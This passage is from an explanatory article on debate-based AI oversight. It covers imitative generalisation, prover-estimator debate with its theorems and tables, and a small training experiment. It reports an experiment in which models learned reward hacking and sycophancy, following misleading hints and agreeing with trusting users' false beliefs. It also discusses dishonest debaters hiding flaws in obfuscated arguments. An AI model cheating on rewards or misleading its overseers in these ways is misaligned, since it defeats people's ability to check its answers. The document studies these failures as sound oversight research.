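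Similarity is even harder to define outside mathematics. To plant a problem about forecasting delays on a transit line, Bob would need a line whose delays he knows and Alice doesn't. But the debaters are normally copies of one model, so they learned from the same cities. Bob could invent a city and simulate its trains, but then the debaters would have to argue about whether the simulation resembles a real city, which may be no easier to settle than the original forecast.

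### Writing down what the data taught

Planted problems can expose a debater who is bluffing, but they don't help a debater who knows something but can't explain why it's true. Barnes gave Filan an example from physics. One debater has tried many problems and found that arguments about energy give the right answer more often than arguments about forces. The other claims the opposite. Both rely on experience rather than a logical argument. The first could split the examples in half, claim that the energy approach did well on each half, and invite the opponent to challenge either claim. But the debaters would have to go through the examples again every time a question like this came up.

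Imitative generalisation tries to go through the data only once and record the lessons in a form people can use. Christiano proposed it in 2020 as "learning the prior". In *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*, Barnes (2021) explained a simplified version, which she described as closer to a research proposal than an algorithm.

The method searches for a set of written assumptions, *z*. These might be rules for interpreting images, physical constants, or principles that help explain history. They can express uncertainty as well as definite claims. A good *z* has to look plausible to people before they see the data, and people who accept it have to be able to predict the data well. The search looks for the *z* with the highest score:

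score(*z*) = log *P*(*z*) + Σ log *P*(*y* | *x*, *z*)

*P*(*z*) is how probable people find the assumptions before seeing the data. For each question *x* in the data with a known answer *y*, *P*(*y* | *x*, *z*) is the probability people would assign to that answer if they took *z* as given. Σ means adding up these terms over all the data. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence, the assumptions with the highest score are the ones people would find most probable if they could take in all the data at once.

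Nobody has time to make that many judgements, so models learn to make most of them.

1. People judge how plausible various texts are, usually by comparing two at a time. They also judge how likely particular answers are if a text is true. Two models learn to imitate these judgements.
2. A search program uses the two models to look for the text with the highest score.
3. As the search reaches new kinds of text, people judge some of those too, and the models train on the new judgements.
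4. People use the winning text to answer a sample of new questions, and a third model learns to imitate their answers. This model then answers the rest.

### A small example with dogs

Barnes illustrates the method with people who know what dogs are but can't tell breeds apart. They have labelled photos in which every husky happens to be standing on snow. They have to label new photos in which some huskies are on grass.

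Suppose there are 20 labelled photos, ten of huskies and ten of other dogs, and the search compares three sets of instructions. The figures below are invented and use natural logarithms.

| Instructions | Plausibility before seeing the photos | Probability given to each correct label | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf | 1 in 100 | 90% | −6.7 |
| A husky is any dog in a photo whose bottom half is mostly white | 1 in 100,000 | 90% | −13.6 |
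| A husky is a small dog with short legs | 1 in 100 | 50% | −18.5 |

The first score is log 0.01 + 20 × log 0.9, or −4.6 − 2.1. The first two instructions fit the photos equally well, so only people's judgement about what defines a breed distinguishes them. People given the first instructions correctly label a husky on grass. A neural network trained directly on the photos could have learned either rule, because nothing in its design makes it more likely to rely on the dog than on the snow.

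Enough data can still outweigh what people find plausible. If the snow rule gave each correct label a 91% chance and the wolf rule stayed at 90%, the snow rule would overtake it after about 625 photos. The search would then need to find a better text, such as "a large, wolf-like dog, usually photographed on snow".

Barnes was also concerned about a more serious failure than mislabelled huskies. Training data usually contains mistakes. A model that has learned how the labellers behave can predict those mistakes, so it scores better than a model that reports what is in the photo. Ordinary training therefore favours the model that predicts the labellers, and nobody knows what it will do on questions that people can't check. Imitative generalisation uses neural networks only to imitate people on the kinds of question those people answered in training, and relies on human judgement to get from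 those questions to unfamiliar ones.

In a debate, *z* would supply the missing reasons. The debaters who disagree about energy and forces could look up in *z* when each approach works. Alice could defend her forecast of chronic delays by citing an assumption from *z* about what makes transit lines unreliable, without reconstructing it from the records of hundreds of cities. Barnes told Filan that some branches of a debate would then end in ordinary reasoning and others in something learned from the data.

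A search that scores 10,000 candidate texts against a million examples takes ten billion judgements, as many as going through all the examples again for 10,000 separate answers. But developers would need to run the search only once.

### When the assumptions are too long to read

The instructions for recognising huskies fit in a sentence, but a text *z* containing everything a large model has learned would be far too long for anyone to read. Barnes proposes using debate or amplification to help people work with it. One debater might argue that a particular passage makes the whole text less plausible. Barnes notes that this requires a trustworthy model with enough time to read *z* and pull out the relevant parts.

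Obfuscation can return here, because both parts of the score now depend on arguments about something nobody has read in full. Suppose *z* contains a million statements and one is badly wrong. A debater may be sure that *z* leads to an absurd forecast and still not know which statement is wrong. Random checks would almost certainly miss it. Some individually reasonable statements may also be absurd in combination, and checking them one at a time won't reveal that.

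The labelled data gives some protection, because a false assumption that leads to wrong answers on many of the examples lowers the score, and the search moves on. But a false assumption that affects only new questions does not change the part of the score that depends on the data. People were supposed to catch such errors by judging plausibility, though their judgement becomes unreliable when *z* is too long to read.

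The search has no dishonest debater to hide the flaw on purpose, which should make bad cases rarer, as in amplification. However, the search looks for whatever scores highest, and that includes texts that people overrate. A model could also store *z* as a tree too large to write out, unpacking one branch whenever a debater needs it. That would solve the storage problem, but people would again have to trust a tree after seeing only one path through it.

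A short *z* can be just as hard to check. One such assumption is "copy the output of this large neural network". It predicts the labelled data extremely well but leaves people with the same opaque system. Barnes told Filan that people would have to give this assumption a low plausibility. If the network contained any structure that people could understand, a version of *z* that revealed it should then score higher. She called this idea confusing and didn't know how to represent *z* to make this work.

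### Text or an annotated network

Plain text has other problems besides length. A training program can calculate which small changes will improve a neural network, but there is no equally simple way to improve a long document. Barnes suggests that people could demonstrate how to revise the text and a model could learn to imitate them. Her greatest worry is that some knowledge may not fit into words at any reasonable length. People are good at vision, but even in the dog example, showing someone photos is probably easier than describing every breed. It is much less clear how to write instructions that would let a person predict a protein's shape as AlphaFold does.

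Barnes therefore considers making *z* a neural network with written notes on what its parts do. The notes might describe one neuron as detecting dogs' ears and another as determining whether the dog is a husky. The search would adjust the network and the notes together. People could use the network to label photos without understanding how it detects an ear, so the notes could be much shorter than a complete description.

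But the notes might be wrong. If the snow detector has a note reading "husky detector", the labels for the original photos are just as good. Barnes hopes that people would notice the mistake by looking at the connections, since a real husky detector should respond to ears, fur and a tail. This brings the method close to interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks. Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher, had proposed a similar idea called microscope AI, in which researchers extract a trained network's knowledge and use it without ever running the network as a product. Both ideas need a version of the network's knowledge that people can understand, and such a version may not exist.

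The performance ceiling could reappear here. If a readable *z* can hold only part of what an ordinary network learns, debaters who rely on it will lose some correct answers. In 2021 Barnes told Filan that the core difficulty was finding a form that people can understand and that is about as easy to train as a large neural network. She didn't think they had anything that would work yet.

### Later work on the idea

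Later work has mostly clarified the problem. Irving raised further issues in April 2022, and *Notes on learning the prior* tries to explain them by first reconstructing Christiano's idea. It treats the idea as an instructive exercise rather than a complete plan.

The closest experiment came from a different line of research. In *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible*, Biddulph and colleagues (2026) stored what a language model learned in its written instructions instead of its network. A second language model repeatedly rewrote the instructions to earn a higher reward. They tested this on three tasks with deliberately flawed rewards. In one, half of the multiple-choice questions came with a hint pointing to a wrong answer, and the model was rewarded for following the hint. In another, it was rewarded for agreeing with users' false ideas when the users were trusting, but not when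 they were sceptical.

The resulting instructions usually described the cheating in plain English. Models that had learned to cheat at similar rates through ordinary reinforcement learning mentioned it less consistently in their written reasoning. When another model deleted the instructions to cheat, cheating generally fell and the legitimate improvements remained. This is encouraging for readable assumptions, but the instructions were short enough for a person to read, so the experiment couldn't reveal obfuscation. The search also didn't score how plausible people found the text. A reader of the post pointed out strong similarities to imitative generalisation, but knew of no experiments on that method itself.

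Two of the limitations that Biddulph and colleagues report would matter for a much longer *z*. If the model already cheated before the search began, the instructions didn't have to mention cheating, so a readable text may omit habits that the model reading it already has. In a few cases, innocent-looking phrases still encouraged cheating after the main description of it was deleted.

In two of the three tasks, none of the readable instructions earned as much reward as reinforcement learning did. Giving the rewriting model examples from a model trained with reinforcement learning closed part of the gap. Biddulph and colleagues think better methods could close more of it, but acknowledge that some strategies may be inherently hard to put into words.

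## Prover-estimator debate

In the debates described so far, Bob loses if he can't say which of Alice's subclaims is false. In prover-estimator debate, he only has to estimate how likely each subclaim is to be true, and Alice gains only if she can tell whether his estimates are too high or too low.

Brown-Cohen and Irving announced the protocol in June 2025, after giving up on planted problems. The main theorem in the first version of their paper contained an error. The July 2026 version corrects it by changing the theorem's measure of an argument's fragility.

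### The rounds of a debate

Alice is the prover and Bob is the estimator. Each split produces *q* subclaims, and a debate goes through *d* splits. A constant ρ sets how fast the rewards grow.

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob gives the probability that the answer is yes. The judge draws a yes or a no at random with that probability. Alice receives a small starting reward, 1/ρ<sup>*d*+1</sup>, if the draw matches her answer.
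2. Alice says whether Bob's estimate is too high, too low or about right. She then splits the claim into *q* subclaims that together settle it.
3. Bob estimates how likely each subclaim is to be true. He also says how the subclaims depend on each other, for example that exactly one of them is false.
4. These estimates imply a new probability for the claim Alice split. If it differs from Bob's earlier estimate in the direction Alice named, she gains the difference multiplied by the stake for that round. If it differs in the other direction, she loses that amount.
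5. Alice picks one subclaim, and the debate returns to step 2 with a stake ρ times as large.
6. After *d* splits, Alice names a direction one last time and the judge decides whether the remaining claim is true. She gains or loses the gap between the verdict and Bob's last estimate, at a stake of 1.

Bob loses whatever Alice gains. If the judge needs to see part of Alice's argument in the last step, a copy of Alice that hasn't seen the debate supplies it, so she can't adapt the argument to the path the debate took.

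In recursive debate, the opponent chooses which subclaim to examine. Here Alice chooses, because each round tests Bob's estimates.

### One hidden flaw among many subclaims

Suppose Alice gives a wrong answer and defends it with ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. In a recursive debate, Bob would have to guess which subclaim to challenge, so Alice would win nine times out of ten.

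Under the new rules, Bob gives Alice's answer a probability of 0, because he knows it is wrong. He then gives each subclaim a 90% chance of being true and adds that exactly one is false. Those estimates still imply that Alice's answer has no chance of being right, so she gains nothing by splitting it into subclaims.

She now has to pick a subclaim and say whether Bob's 90% is too low or too high. If she says it is too low, she gains 0.1 the nine times in ten that the subclaim is true and loses 0.9 the one time in ten that it is false, so her average reward is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0. Saying "too high" also averages 0. With *q* subclaims, both terms are (1 − 1/*q*) × 1/*q*, so they always cancel.

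Splitting again doesn't help her, because Bob can spread his doubt over the new subclaims too.

| Levels of ten subclaims | Chance that Alice wins a recursive debate | Her final reward against Bob's estimates | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | +0.1 in 90% of debates, −0.9 in 10% | 0 |
| 2 | 99% | +0.01 in 99%, −0.99 in 1% | 0 |
| 3 | 99.9% | +0.001 in 99.9%, −0.999 in 0.1% | 0 |

In the debate about RSA-2048, Bob can run the Miller–Rabin test and give "RSA-2048 is prime" a probability of 0. If Alice divides the range into ten intervals that are equally likely to contain the smaller factor, he gives each a 10% chance without having to find the factor.

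Brown-Cohen and Irving compare this to reviewing a program whose author put all the logic into one giant function. The reviewer is almost sure that the program has bugs but can't say where, and the author may not know either. The reviewer could still assess the program if the task were to estimate how likely each part is to contain a bug, rather than to point to one.

### Stable arguments

Bob can abuse this freedom when Alice is right. He can give her answer a low probability, then divide the error among so many of her subclaims that each estimate is only slightly wrong. Alice can catch him only if her argument is stable, meaning that small errors in the subclaims can't add up to a large error in the conclusion.

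A split is ρ-stable if errors of at most ε in Bob's subclaim estimates always lead to an error of at most ρ × ε in the implied probability of the main claim.

For example, suppose a drug counts as effective if more than half of 12 studies are sound and favourable, and eight of them are. To make the drug look certainly ineffective, Bob must always treat at least two of the eight as bad. He can avoid saying which two by giving each of the eight a 25% chance of being bad. An error of 100% in the conclusion therefore requires an error of at least 25% for some study, so ρ is 4.

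| What the claim requires | Sound, favourable studies | Errors needed to overturn it | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than half of 12 studies | 12 | 6 | 2 |
| More than half of 12 studies | 10 | 4 | 2.5 |
| More than half of 12 studies | 8 | 2 | 4 |
| More than half of 12 studies | 7 | 1 | 7 |
| All 12 studies | 12 | 1 | 12 |

In each row, ρ is the second column divided by the third. Researchers who combine medical studies already run a similar check by leaving out one study at a time to see whether the conclusion changes.

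The July 2026 correction changed how this definition measures Bob's errors. The first version used conditional probabilities, his estimates for each subclaim given the answers to earlier ones. The corrected version uses marginal probabilities, his overall estimates for each subclaim. The two can differ greatly when errors occur together.

Suppose all 12 studies are sound and favourable. If Bob may give each study at most a 5% chance of being bad, whatever the others turn out to be, he can give at most about a 1 in 90,000 chance to six or more being bad. But he could instead say that there is a 10% chance that six of them, chosen at random, are all bad. Each study still has a 5% overall chance of being bad, but the chance that the majority fails is now 10%. Some of his conditional estimates are far off, since one bad study makes the others much more suspect. But those estimates apply only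 in the few cases where a study turns out bad, so he may be penalised little for them.

The first version also required ρ to be less than 1, so that errors shrank on the way up the tree. This is impossible with marginal probabilities, because Bob can always say that, with probability ε, enough subclaims are wrong at once to overturn the conclusion.

### Why the stakes grow

When Bob spreads an error in his estimate for a claim over stable subclaims, the error can shrink by at most a factor of ρ. The stakes grow by the same factor, so he gains nothing by delaying an accurate estimate.

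Suppose Alice correctly says that a drug works. Her argument has two levels, and every split has a ρ of 4. The stakes are 1/64 for the starting reward, 1/16 and 1/4 for the two splits, and 1 for the judge's verdict. Bob dishonestly gives her answer a probability of 20%, which is an error of 0.8. He can start telling the truth at any of three points.

| When the truth comes out | Size of Bob's error by then | Stake | Alice's gain |
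|---|---|---|---|
| Bob estimates the first set of subclaims honestly | 0.8 | 1/16 | 0.05 |
| Bob estimates the second set honestly | 0.2 | 1/4 | 0.05 |
| Bob never does, and the judge decides | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 |

These are the smallest errors he can make, and Alice always picks the subclaim where his error is largest. Lying about her answer cuts her average starting reward from 1/64 (about 0.016) to about 0.003, but he then loses at least 0.05. So his best policy against an honest Alice is to be honest, and she receives the starting reward of 1/64.

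### What the theorems guarantee

The completeness theorem makes two assumptions about Alice's argument. Every split must be ρ-stable, and Alice must be able to answer every subclaim in the tree correctly. If both hold for a question, then whatever Bob does and however much computing power he has,

honest Alice's average reward ≥ 1/ρ<sup>*d*+1</sup>.

The soundness theorem makes neither assumption. For any strategy Alice uses, Bob has a reply of limited size that ensures

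Alice's average reward ≤ (share of questions she answers correctly)/ρ<sup>*d*+1</sup> + η.

Here η is a small allowance for imperfections in Bob's estimates, which he can reduce by using more computation. A prover who lies on every question earns at most η, however cleverly she hides the flaws.

The equilibrium theorem combines the two. Suppose each of the two assumptions fails on at most a share ε of questions. Measured in units of 1/ρ<sup>*d*+1</sup>, an honest prover earns at least 1 − 2ε on average. A prover who is wrong on a share *s* of questions earns at most 1 − *s* + ε if Bob makes η as small as ε of these units. If training also leaves each debater up to ε short of its best possible play, the prover has no reason to switch to honesty only when

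*s* < 5ε.

So if stability and Alice's knowledge each hold on 99% of questions, the trained prover is right on more than 95% of them.

This guarantee holds on average, so a single debate may reward the wrong side, as in the example with one hidden flaw, where Alice usually gained a little.

The equilibrium is also a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which Alice commits to a strategy and Bob then finds his best reply. To imitate this in training, the inventors recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice, so that she always learns against a well-prepared opponent. The theorem doesn't show that ordinary training will reach the equilibrium, and Guan and Hou (2026) report in *When Debate Fails* that it didn't in their experiments.

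If Bob does play well, developers can use Alice's average reward to detect problems without knowing the right answers. A low average means that she is lying, that her arguments are too fragile, or that she can't answer her own subclaims.

### How Bob matches the truth without knowing it

Equal probabilities were enough when neither debater knew anything about where the flaw was, but Alice will usually know something. She might have noticed that flaws occur more often in subclaims about measurement than in those about theory. If Bob's estimates ignore this, she can pick a subclaim about theory, say that his estimate is too low, and gain on average.

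The proof constructs a Bob who gives Alice no such opening. His estimates start by treating every combination of true and false subclaims as equally likely. The proof then checks whether any test Alice could compute distinguishes these estimates from the truth, averaged over many questions. If one does, the proof adjusts the estimates to remove the difference and checks again. This repeated correction is known as online gradient descent, and a standard result limits how many adjustments it takes.

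Bob may still not know which subclaim is false. But Alice doesn't have enough computing power to distinguish random answers drawn from his probabilities from the true answers, so she can't predict whether his probabilities are too high or too low.

The price is high. With *q* subclaims there are 2<sup>*q*</sup> possible combinations of answers, and the proof pays for them three times: in the number of adjustments, in the work each one takes, and in writing out a probability for every combination. The limit on Bob's size grows in proportion to

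*q* × 2<sup>3*q*</sup> × *n* × *d*²/η²,

where *n* is the length of the question. Each unit of this work may include running Alice once.

| Subclaims per split (*q*) | *q* × 2<sup>3*q*</sup> |
|---|---|
| 2 | 128 |
| 5 | About 160,000 |
| 10 | About 11 billion |
| 12 | About 820 billion |
| 20 | About 2 × 10<sup>19</sup> |

Theorists can treat this factor as a constant because *q* stays the same as questions get longer, but developers would have to keep *q* very small.

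The allowance η also raises the limit on Bob's work. It has to be smaller than the honest reward of 1/ρ<sup>*d*+1</sup>, or Alice could earn as much by lying. The factor 1/η² therefore grows by a factor of ρ² with each level, while the full tree grows by a factor of *q*. In the drug example, with ρ = 4 and 12 subclaims, the limit on Bob's work grows 16-fold per level and the tree only 12-fold. By this measure, Bob would do better to read the whole tree. A majority with ρ = 4 needs more than 16 subclaims per split before the proof guarantees Bob less work than reading the whole tree, and with that many subclaims the factor in the table exceeds 10<sup>16</sup>. These are upper limits, and a trained Bob might need far less work.

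The proof also doesn't provide a practical way to find Bob. Although he is relatively small, each adjustment in the search compares his estimates with the true answers, and working those out can take exponential time. *Computational Complexity Theory*, a list of open problems written for the first version by the UK AI Security Institute, where Irving works, describes such an exponential-time step as probably unavoidable. One open problem is to prove that, or to find natural assumptions under which a faster method exists. Another is whether honest Alice could manage with less accurate probabilities, since completeness requires her to know where Bob's error is largest.

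### A simpler protocol with the same limit

In October 2026, Li and colleagues replaced the estimates with a rule that Bob can follow without knowing whether any subclaim is true. Alice splits the claim into subclaims and answers each one. Bob calculates ρ for that split, and Alice loses immediately if ρ is above an agreed limit. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities that depend only on how the subclaims combine, and the debate continues on that subclaim.

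Suppose Alice falsely says that eight of 12 studies are sound and favourable. At most six can be, because with any more the drug would count as effective. At least two of her eight answers are therefore false. If Bob picks one of the eight at random, he has at least a one in four chance of picking a false one. After *d* levels, the chance that he has reached a false leaf is at least 1/ρ<sup>*d*</sup>.

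With six levels, a single debate has a one in 4,096 chance of catching the lie. About 12,300 debates would catch it with 95% probability, compared with almost three million leaves in the full tree. An honest Alice with a stable argument wins every debate.

This protocol has stronger guarantees than the original. It works for each question, not just on average, and each debater does best by being honest, whatever the other does. Li and colleagues expect that to make training more stable. Both protocols cover the same class of arguments, because ρ-stability is the same as fractional block sensitivity, a quantity that complexity theorists already used to measure how many random checks it takes to verify a proof.

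### Chains in which every step must hold

The arguments that caused problems in 2020 were mostly chains, where the conclusion fails if any step is wrong. For a true claim that depends on *q* steps all being true, the value of ρ can be derived in two lines.

Bob can say that exactly one step is false and that each is equally likely to be the one. Each estimate is then off by only 1/*q*, but the conclusion is off by 1, so ρ is at least *q*. It can't be higher, because the chance that at least one step is false is never more than the sum of the separate chances, which is at most *q* × ε. Hence

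ρ = *q*.

The search grows with ρ<sup>*d*</sup> and the tree with *q*<sup>*d*</sup>, so the search saves work over an exhaustive one only if ρ is smaller than *q*. For a tree with 12 subclaims at each of six levels, the possible savings are as follows.

| Type of split | ρ | ρ<sup>6</sup> |
|---|---|---|
| Majority, with all 12 subclaims true | 2 | 64 |
| Majority, with eight true | 4 | 4,096 |
| Majority, with seven true | 7 | 117,649 |
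| Chain, with all 12 true | 12 | 2,985,984 |

The last figure is the number of leaves in the whole tree. For a chain, the protocol gains nothing over checking everything.

If developers set ρ at 4 and rely on chains doing well enough, Bob can profit from denying a true answer. Suppose honest Alice defends a true answer with two levels of 12 steps each. Bob gives her answer a probability of 0, then spreads his error so that it shrinks to 1/12 at the first level and 1/144 at the second, while the stakes grow only fourfold at each level. At the end Alice gains 1/144, or about 0.007, which is less than half of the 0.016 she would have received from an honest Bob at the start.

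A fragile argument therefore doesn't let a liar win, but it can deprive an honest debater of the reward for a correct answer. Brown-Cohen and Irving say that stability is necessary for usefulness but not for safety. The protocol protects people from obfuscated arguments but doesn't let them use honest arguments with the same structure, so those arguments can't raise the performance ceiling.

Someone who can identify the false step can easily deny the chain. In that case ρ is 1, because Bob would have to be completely wrong about that step for the conclusion to hold. But obfuscation works because neither debater can identify the false step.

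A cleverer protocol of the same general kind wouldn't help. Li and colleagues prove that a checker needs at least 0.9 × ρ<sup>*d*</sup> human judgements to be right at least 95% of the time, if every leaf is a different question and every split has at least that ρ. For the chain in the table, that is about 2.7 million of the three million leaves. This holds even if an honest Bob helps the checker and both can see the entire tree. The bound counts the judgements that Bob predicts as well as those a person makes, so it is consistent with doubly-efficient debate, which needs one human judgement but requires the debaters to work through the whole argument.

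The proof treats human judgement as a black box. Li and colleagues think a better protocol might exploit the fact that Bob can solve the same problems as Alice. They also consider opening the black box, which produced much stronger results for computer programs. But this would require having something like the source code of human judgement, which they think is implausible.

### Barnes and the authors on what had changed

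Barnes praised the mathematics in her response to the June 2025 announcement, but wrote that the paper shouldn't much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods based on decomposition. She thought its title, which describes the method as avoiding obfuscation, was a bit misleading and expected the authors to change it, but the 2026 version kept the same title.

Jacob Pfau, who works on debate with Irving, asked Barnes to explain. He thought the paper should be significant news to most people who knew about obfuscation, since it showed that obfuscation need not let liars win. Perhaps Barnes had always known that only completeness was at risk, or perhaps she thought that proving only that a suitable Bob exists was too weak a result to matter in practice.

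Barnes said she had always seen obfuscation as a completeness problem. A judge could already defeat it by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. The challenge in 2020 was to tell a certain class of honest arguments apart from dishonest ones, and she didn't think the new protocol did this for the original examples.

The authors conceded much of this, and their announcement had already acknowledged that the paper doesn't settle whether most questions have stable arguments. The derivation for chains also supports Barnes. When another reader asked which claims might lack a stable argument, Barnes replied that the definition seemed to rule out any argument in which errors accumulate, including proofs that need every step to be correct. The corrected definition allows such arguments, but they still require the full amount of computation needed to search them.

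Prover-estimator debate has one advantage over a policy of ignoring suspicious arguments. The policy requires somebody to decide which arguments are suspicious, and the physics debates suggested that judges can't. In prover-estimator debate, Alice's reward for making an obfuscated argument falls to almost nothing even if nobody recognises it.

Irving added that an argument must be compact as well as stable, and that Alice must know the answers to her own subclaims. Without the last condition, he pointed out, anyone could translate a problem into equations with a lot of built-in redundancy. The equations would nominally provide plenty of independent evidence, but Alice couldn't tell whether each piece was true.

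Bob also has to know roughly what Alice knows. One reader asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. In the example with ten subclaims, she could always pick a true one and say that Bob's 90% is too low, gaining 0.1 every time. With one level and a ρ of 4, an honest answer guarantees her only 1/16, or about 0.06, so she would do better by lying. Irving replied that the theorems assume two debaters with the same knowledge and similar computing power, such as two copies of one model. He thinks Alice shouldn't be able to hide things from a similar model that can see her reasoning, but the guarantee no longer holds if she is a stronger or very different model.

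Another reader asked about judges who consistently underrate claims that sound negative. Irving answered that debate is a faster way of doing a very large evaluation that people could do in principle. If their judgements are systematically biased, that evaluation may be unsafe even without debate. He called this a big issue and hoped for protocols that could withstand some kinds of bias.

Barnes and Pfau mostly agreed about what to do next. Barnes wanted experiments with well-informed judges who engage deeply, in which debate has to produce the right answer very reliably, not just beat a baseline by a statistically significant margin. Pfau suggested a test of how often stable arguments exist. The debaters would see a proof from a textbook, and the judge, who wouldn't see it, would have to decide whether the proof uses a particular theorem. A dishonest debater could describe a different proof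 that is also correct, so the honest one would have to argue about which proof is more natural. Pfau said it was unclear what independent evidence would look like in that test.

### Independent evidence and Lean

Alice can make some fragile arguments sturdier. If a step rests on a single measurement, she can replace it with several and take the majority result. The first version of the paper used this method, which goes back to John von Neumann's work on building reliable machines from unreliable parts. If each measurement has a 10% chance of being misleading, the majority of five independent measurements is wrong about 0.9% of the time, and the majority of 11 about 0.03%.

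The improvement depends on the pieces being independent. If all 11 rely on the same instrument, and it fails 10% of the time, the majority is wrong 10% of the time. Checking the pieces one by one won't reveal this, because each still has the expected error rate. *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate’s stability construction*, a 2026 forum post, calculates that even a correlation of 0.01 between errors makes any amount of evidence worth at most about 100 independent pieces.

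The new definition of stability allows for correlated errors in Bob's estimates, but it doesn't remove this problem. The debate may correctly establish that most of the 12 drug studies are favourable. But if they all share a flaw that nobody has noticed, the drug may still not work. The mistake is then in the claim that a majority of favourable studies shows the drug works, and debating the individual studies won't expose it.

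UK AISI notes that human biases are also strongly correlated between judges and over time. It asks whether debaters could settle questions of independence in a further debate, which would itself need stable arguments.

Even an argument with plenty of evidence usually has a fragile point. UK AISI gives the example of a debater who restates a vague question more precisely before presenting several pieces of evidence. If the restatement is wrong, the evidence won't help, however much there is. The first version's theorems assume that everyone, including Bob, knows the right answer at such points, which UK AISI calls unrealistic for debates in ordinary language. It suspects that accidental mistakes at these points do less harm than deliberate ones, and asks researchers to turn this into a weaker requirement than full stability.

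Mathematical proofs are the clearest case of arguments in which every step must hold. For these, the inventors of prover-estimator debate propose sending subclaims to the proof checker Lean. A proof with 1,000 necessary steps has a ρ of 1,000 if debaters split it into its steps. If Lean checks the whole proof, the debate can treat it as a single leaf with a definite verdict, and Bob can't spread his doubt across the steps.

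In the RSA-2048 debate, Lean could check the proof that any number failing the Miller–Rabin test is composite, and a computer could run the test. An honest Alice then wouldn't need a long argument. A dishonest Alice couldn't reply with a Lean proof that the number is prime, because no such proof exists.

Someone still has to write out the proof in full, as in doubly-efficient debate, though AI systems are increasingly able to do this. People also have to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the claim under debate. This may be simple for a statement about prime numbers but is much harder for one about how a melting iceberg behaves, where the dispute is often over which equations are right.

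## An attempt to train models with prover-estimator debate

The theorems about prover-estimator debate identify the strategies that earn the most reward, but they don't show whether language models would learn those strategies. Guan and Hou of Harvard University tested this in 2026 by training small language models as the prover and the estimator. They call their experiment the first end-to-end implementation of the protocol, and no other seems to have been published. Neither model learned much. This is weak evidence against the protocol, because the researchers changed some of its rules, met few of the theorems' conditions and trained the prover very little.

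When Brown-Cohen and Irving announced prover-estimator debate in 2025, they said the biggest question for experiments was how to design a training setup that demonstrates the theory's predictions. They warned that the rules as written might be too restrictive for a working training algorithm.

### How the training worked

The questions came from QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages that are often several thousand words long. Each debate began with the claim that a particular option was correct. The prover kept splitting claims, and the estimator gave probabilities, until they reached a claim simple enough to judge directly. Two much stronger models, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini and Google's Gemini Flash 2.0, stood in for the human judge. They checked each final claim several times, and the majority verdict counted.

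The prover and the estimator started as identical copies of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a Meta model with about a billion parameters. Training ran for up to 100 iterations. In each iteration, the models debated every claim in a batch three times, and the estimator then trained on the transcripts. The prover trained only every fifth iteration, so it had at most 20 updates. Its training method, GRPO, compares several attempts at the same task and reinforces those with above-average reward for the group. A penalty discouraged the prover from drifting far from the original model.

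The rewards were simpler than in the protocol.

| | Original rules | Training by Guan and Hou |
|---|---|---|
| Prover's moves | Split the claim, pick a subclaim, and say whether the estimate is too high, too low or about right | Split the claim and pick a subclaim |
| What earns the prover a reward | Naming the direction of the estimator's errors, at stakes that grow each round | Finding subclaims where the estimator is wrong, and making splits that lead to correct final answers |
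| Estimator's reward | The opposite of the prover's | −(*y* − *p*)² for each subclaim |

In the last row, *p* is the estimator's probability, and *y* is 1 if the subclaim is true and 0 if it is false. The squared error is called the Brier score, and lower is better. Guan and Hou chose it because the theory relies on an estimator that reports honest probabilities. They give no formula for the prover's reward.

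They also describe two baselines that use the same amount of computation, a model that answers the question directly and ordinary recursive debate, but they report no results for either. Nor do they report accuracy on questions kept out of training. They compare their results only with the same debates between models that weren't learning, so the study can't show whether debate produced a better or worse model than ordinary training would have.

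### What the models learned

For that comparison, Guan and Hou ran debates on 300 held-out questions without updating either model. The Brier scores varied widely. A few were a perfect zero only because the estimator received no penalty when it failed to give a valid probability. Brown-Cohen and colleagues had suggested ways to avoid asking a model to write out a number, such as sampling its answer several times or reading the probability it assigns to the words "yes" and "no".

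Training made the estimator's worst scores less common, but its scores didn't improve steadily, and its accuracy stayed at around 60%. That figure is hard to interpret because Guan and Hou don't report what share of the subclaims were true. If 60% were true, an estimator that called every subclaim true would also reach 60%.

The prover's average reward was mostly negative, with a few brief positive spikes. Its KL divergence, which measures how far a model's outputs have moved from those of the original, stayed almost perfectly flat. Guan and Hou concluded that a prover with no training would probably have behaved about the same.

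They also tried models with three and eight billion parameters, which trained for more iterations, but the estimator's scores still fluctuated and the prover's reward stayed near zero. In a sample debate from the three-billion model, the first subclaim didn't properly represent the original claim, and the next one had little to do with the first. The estimator gave probabilities near 50% throughout, even though it had access to the passage.

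### How the reward becomes noise

Suppose a story is about a sailor named Marten, and the correct answer is that he left his ship because he feared the captain. The prover offers three subclaims: the captain threatened him, he left soon afterward, and he had no other reason to leave. The estimator gives each a 50% chance of being true.

Under the original rules, a prover that understood the story could easily beat this estimator. It would pick the threat, say that 50% is too low, and gain 0.5 when the judge confirms the threat. A prover that can't find the threat in the passage has to guess whether 50% is too low or too high, and loses 0.5 as often as it gains it.

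A slightly better prover that is right 60% of the time would gain 0.1 per debate on average. But each debate ends at +0.5 or −0.5, so it takes about 100 debates to distinguish that average from zero with reasonable confidence. Guan and Hou ran three per claim in each iteration. When results are close to coin flips, all three come out the same about a quarter of the time, and GRPO then has no better attempt to reinforce. Training therefore gives such a prover little help in learning to read the passage more carefully.

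The prover could avoid losses under the original rules by always saying that the estimate is about right, which gives a reward of zero. The mostly negative rewards in the experiment suggest that its prover either didn't have this option or hadn't learned to use it.

The prover might also earn rewards with irrelevant subclaims. Suppose it offers the subclaim that Marten's ship carried timber. This is true and easy to check, and if the estimator gives it a probability of 50%, a prover rewarded for exposing the estimator's errors gets as much as it would for the subclaim about the threat. But the cargo has nothing to do with why Marten left. The original protocol assumes an agreed rule for working out the answer to a claim from the answers to its subclaims. Li and colleagues let this rule reject a split that isn't clearly valid. Guan and Hou had no such check, and they acknowledge that their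 prover was free to produce irrelevant subclaims.

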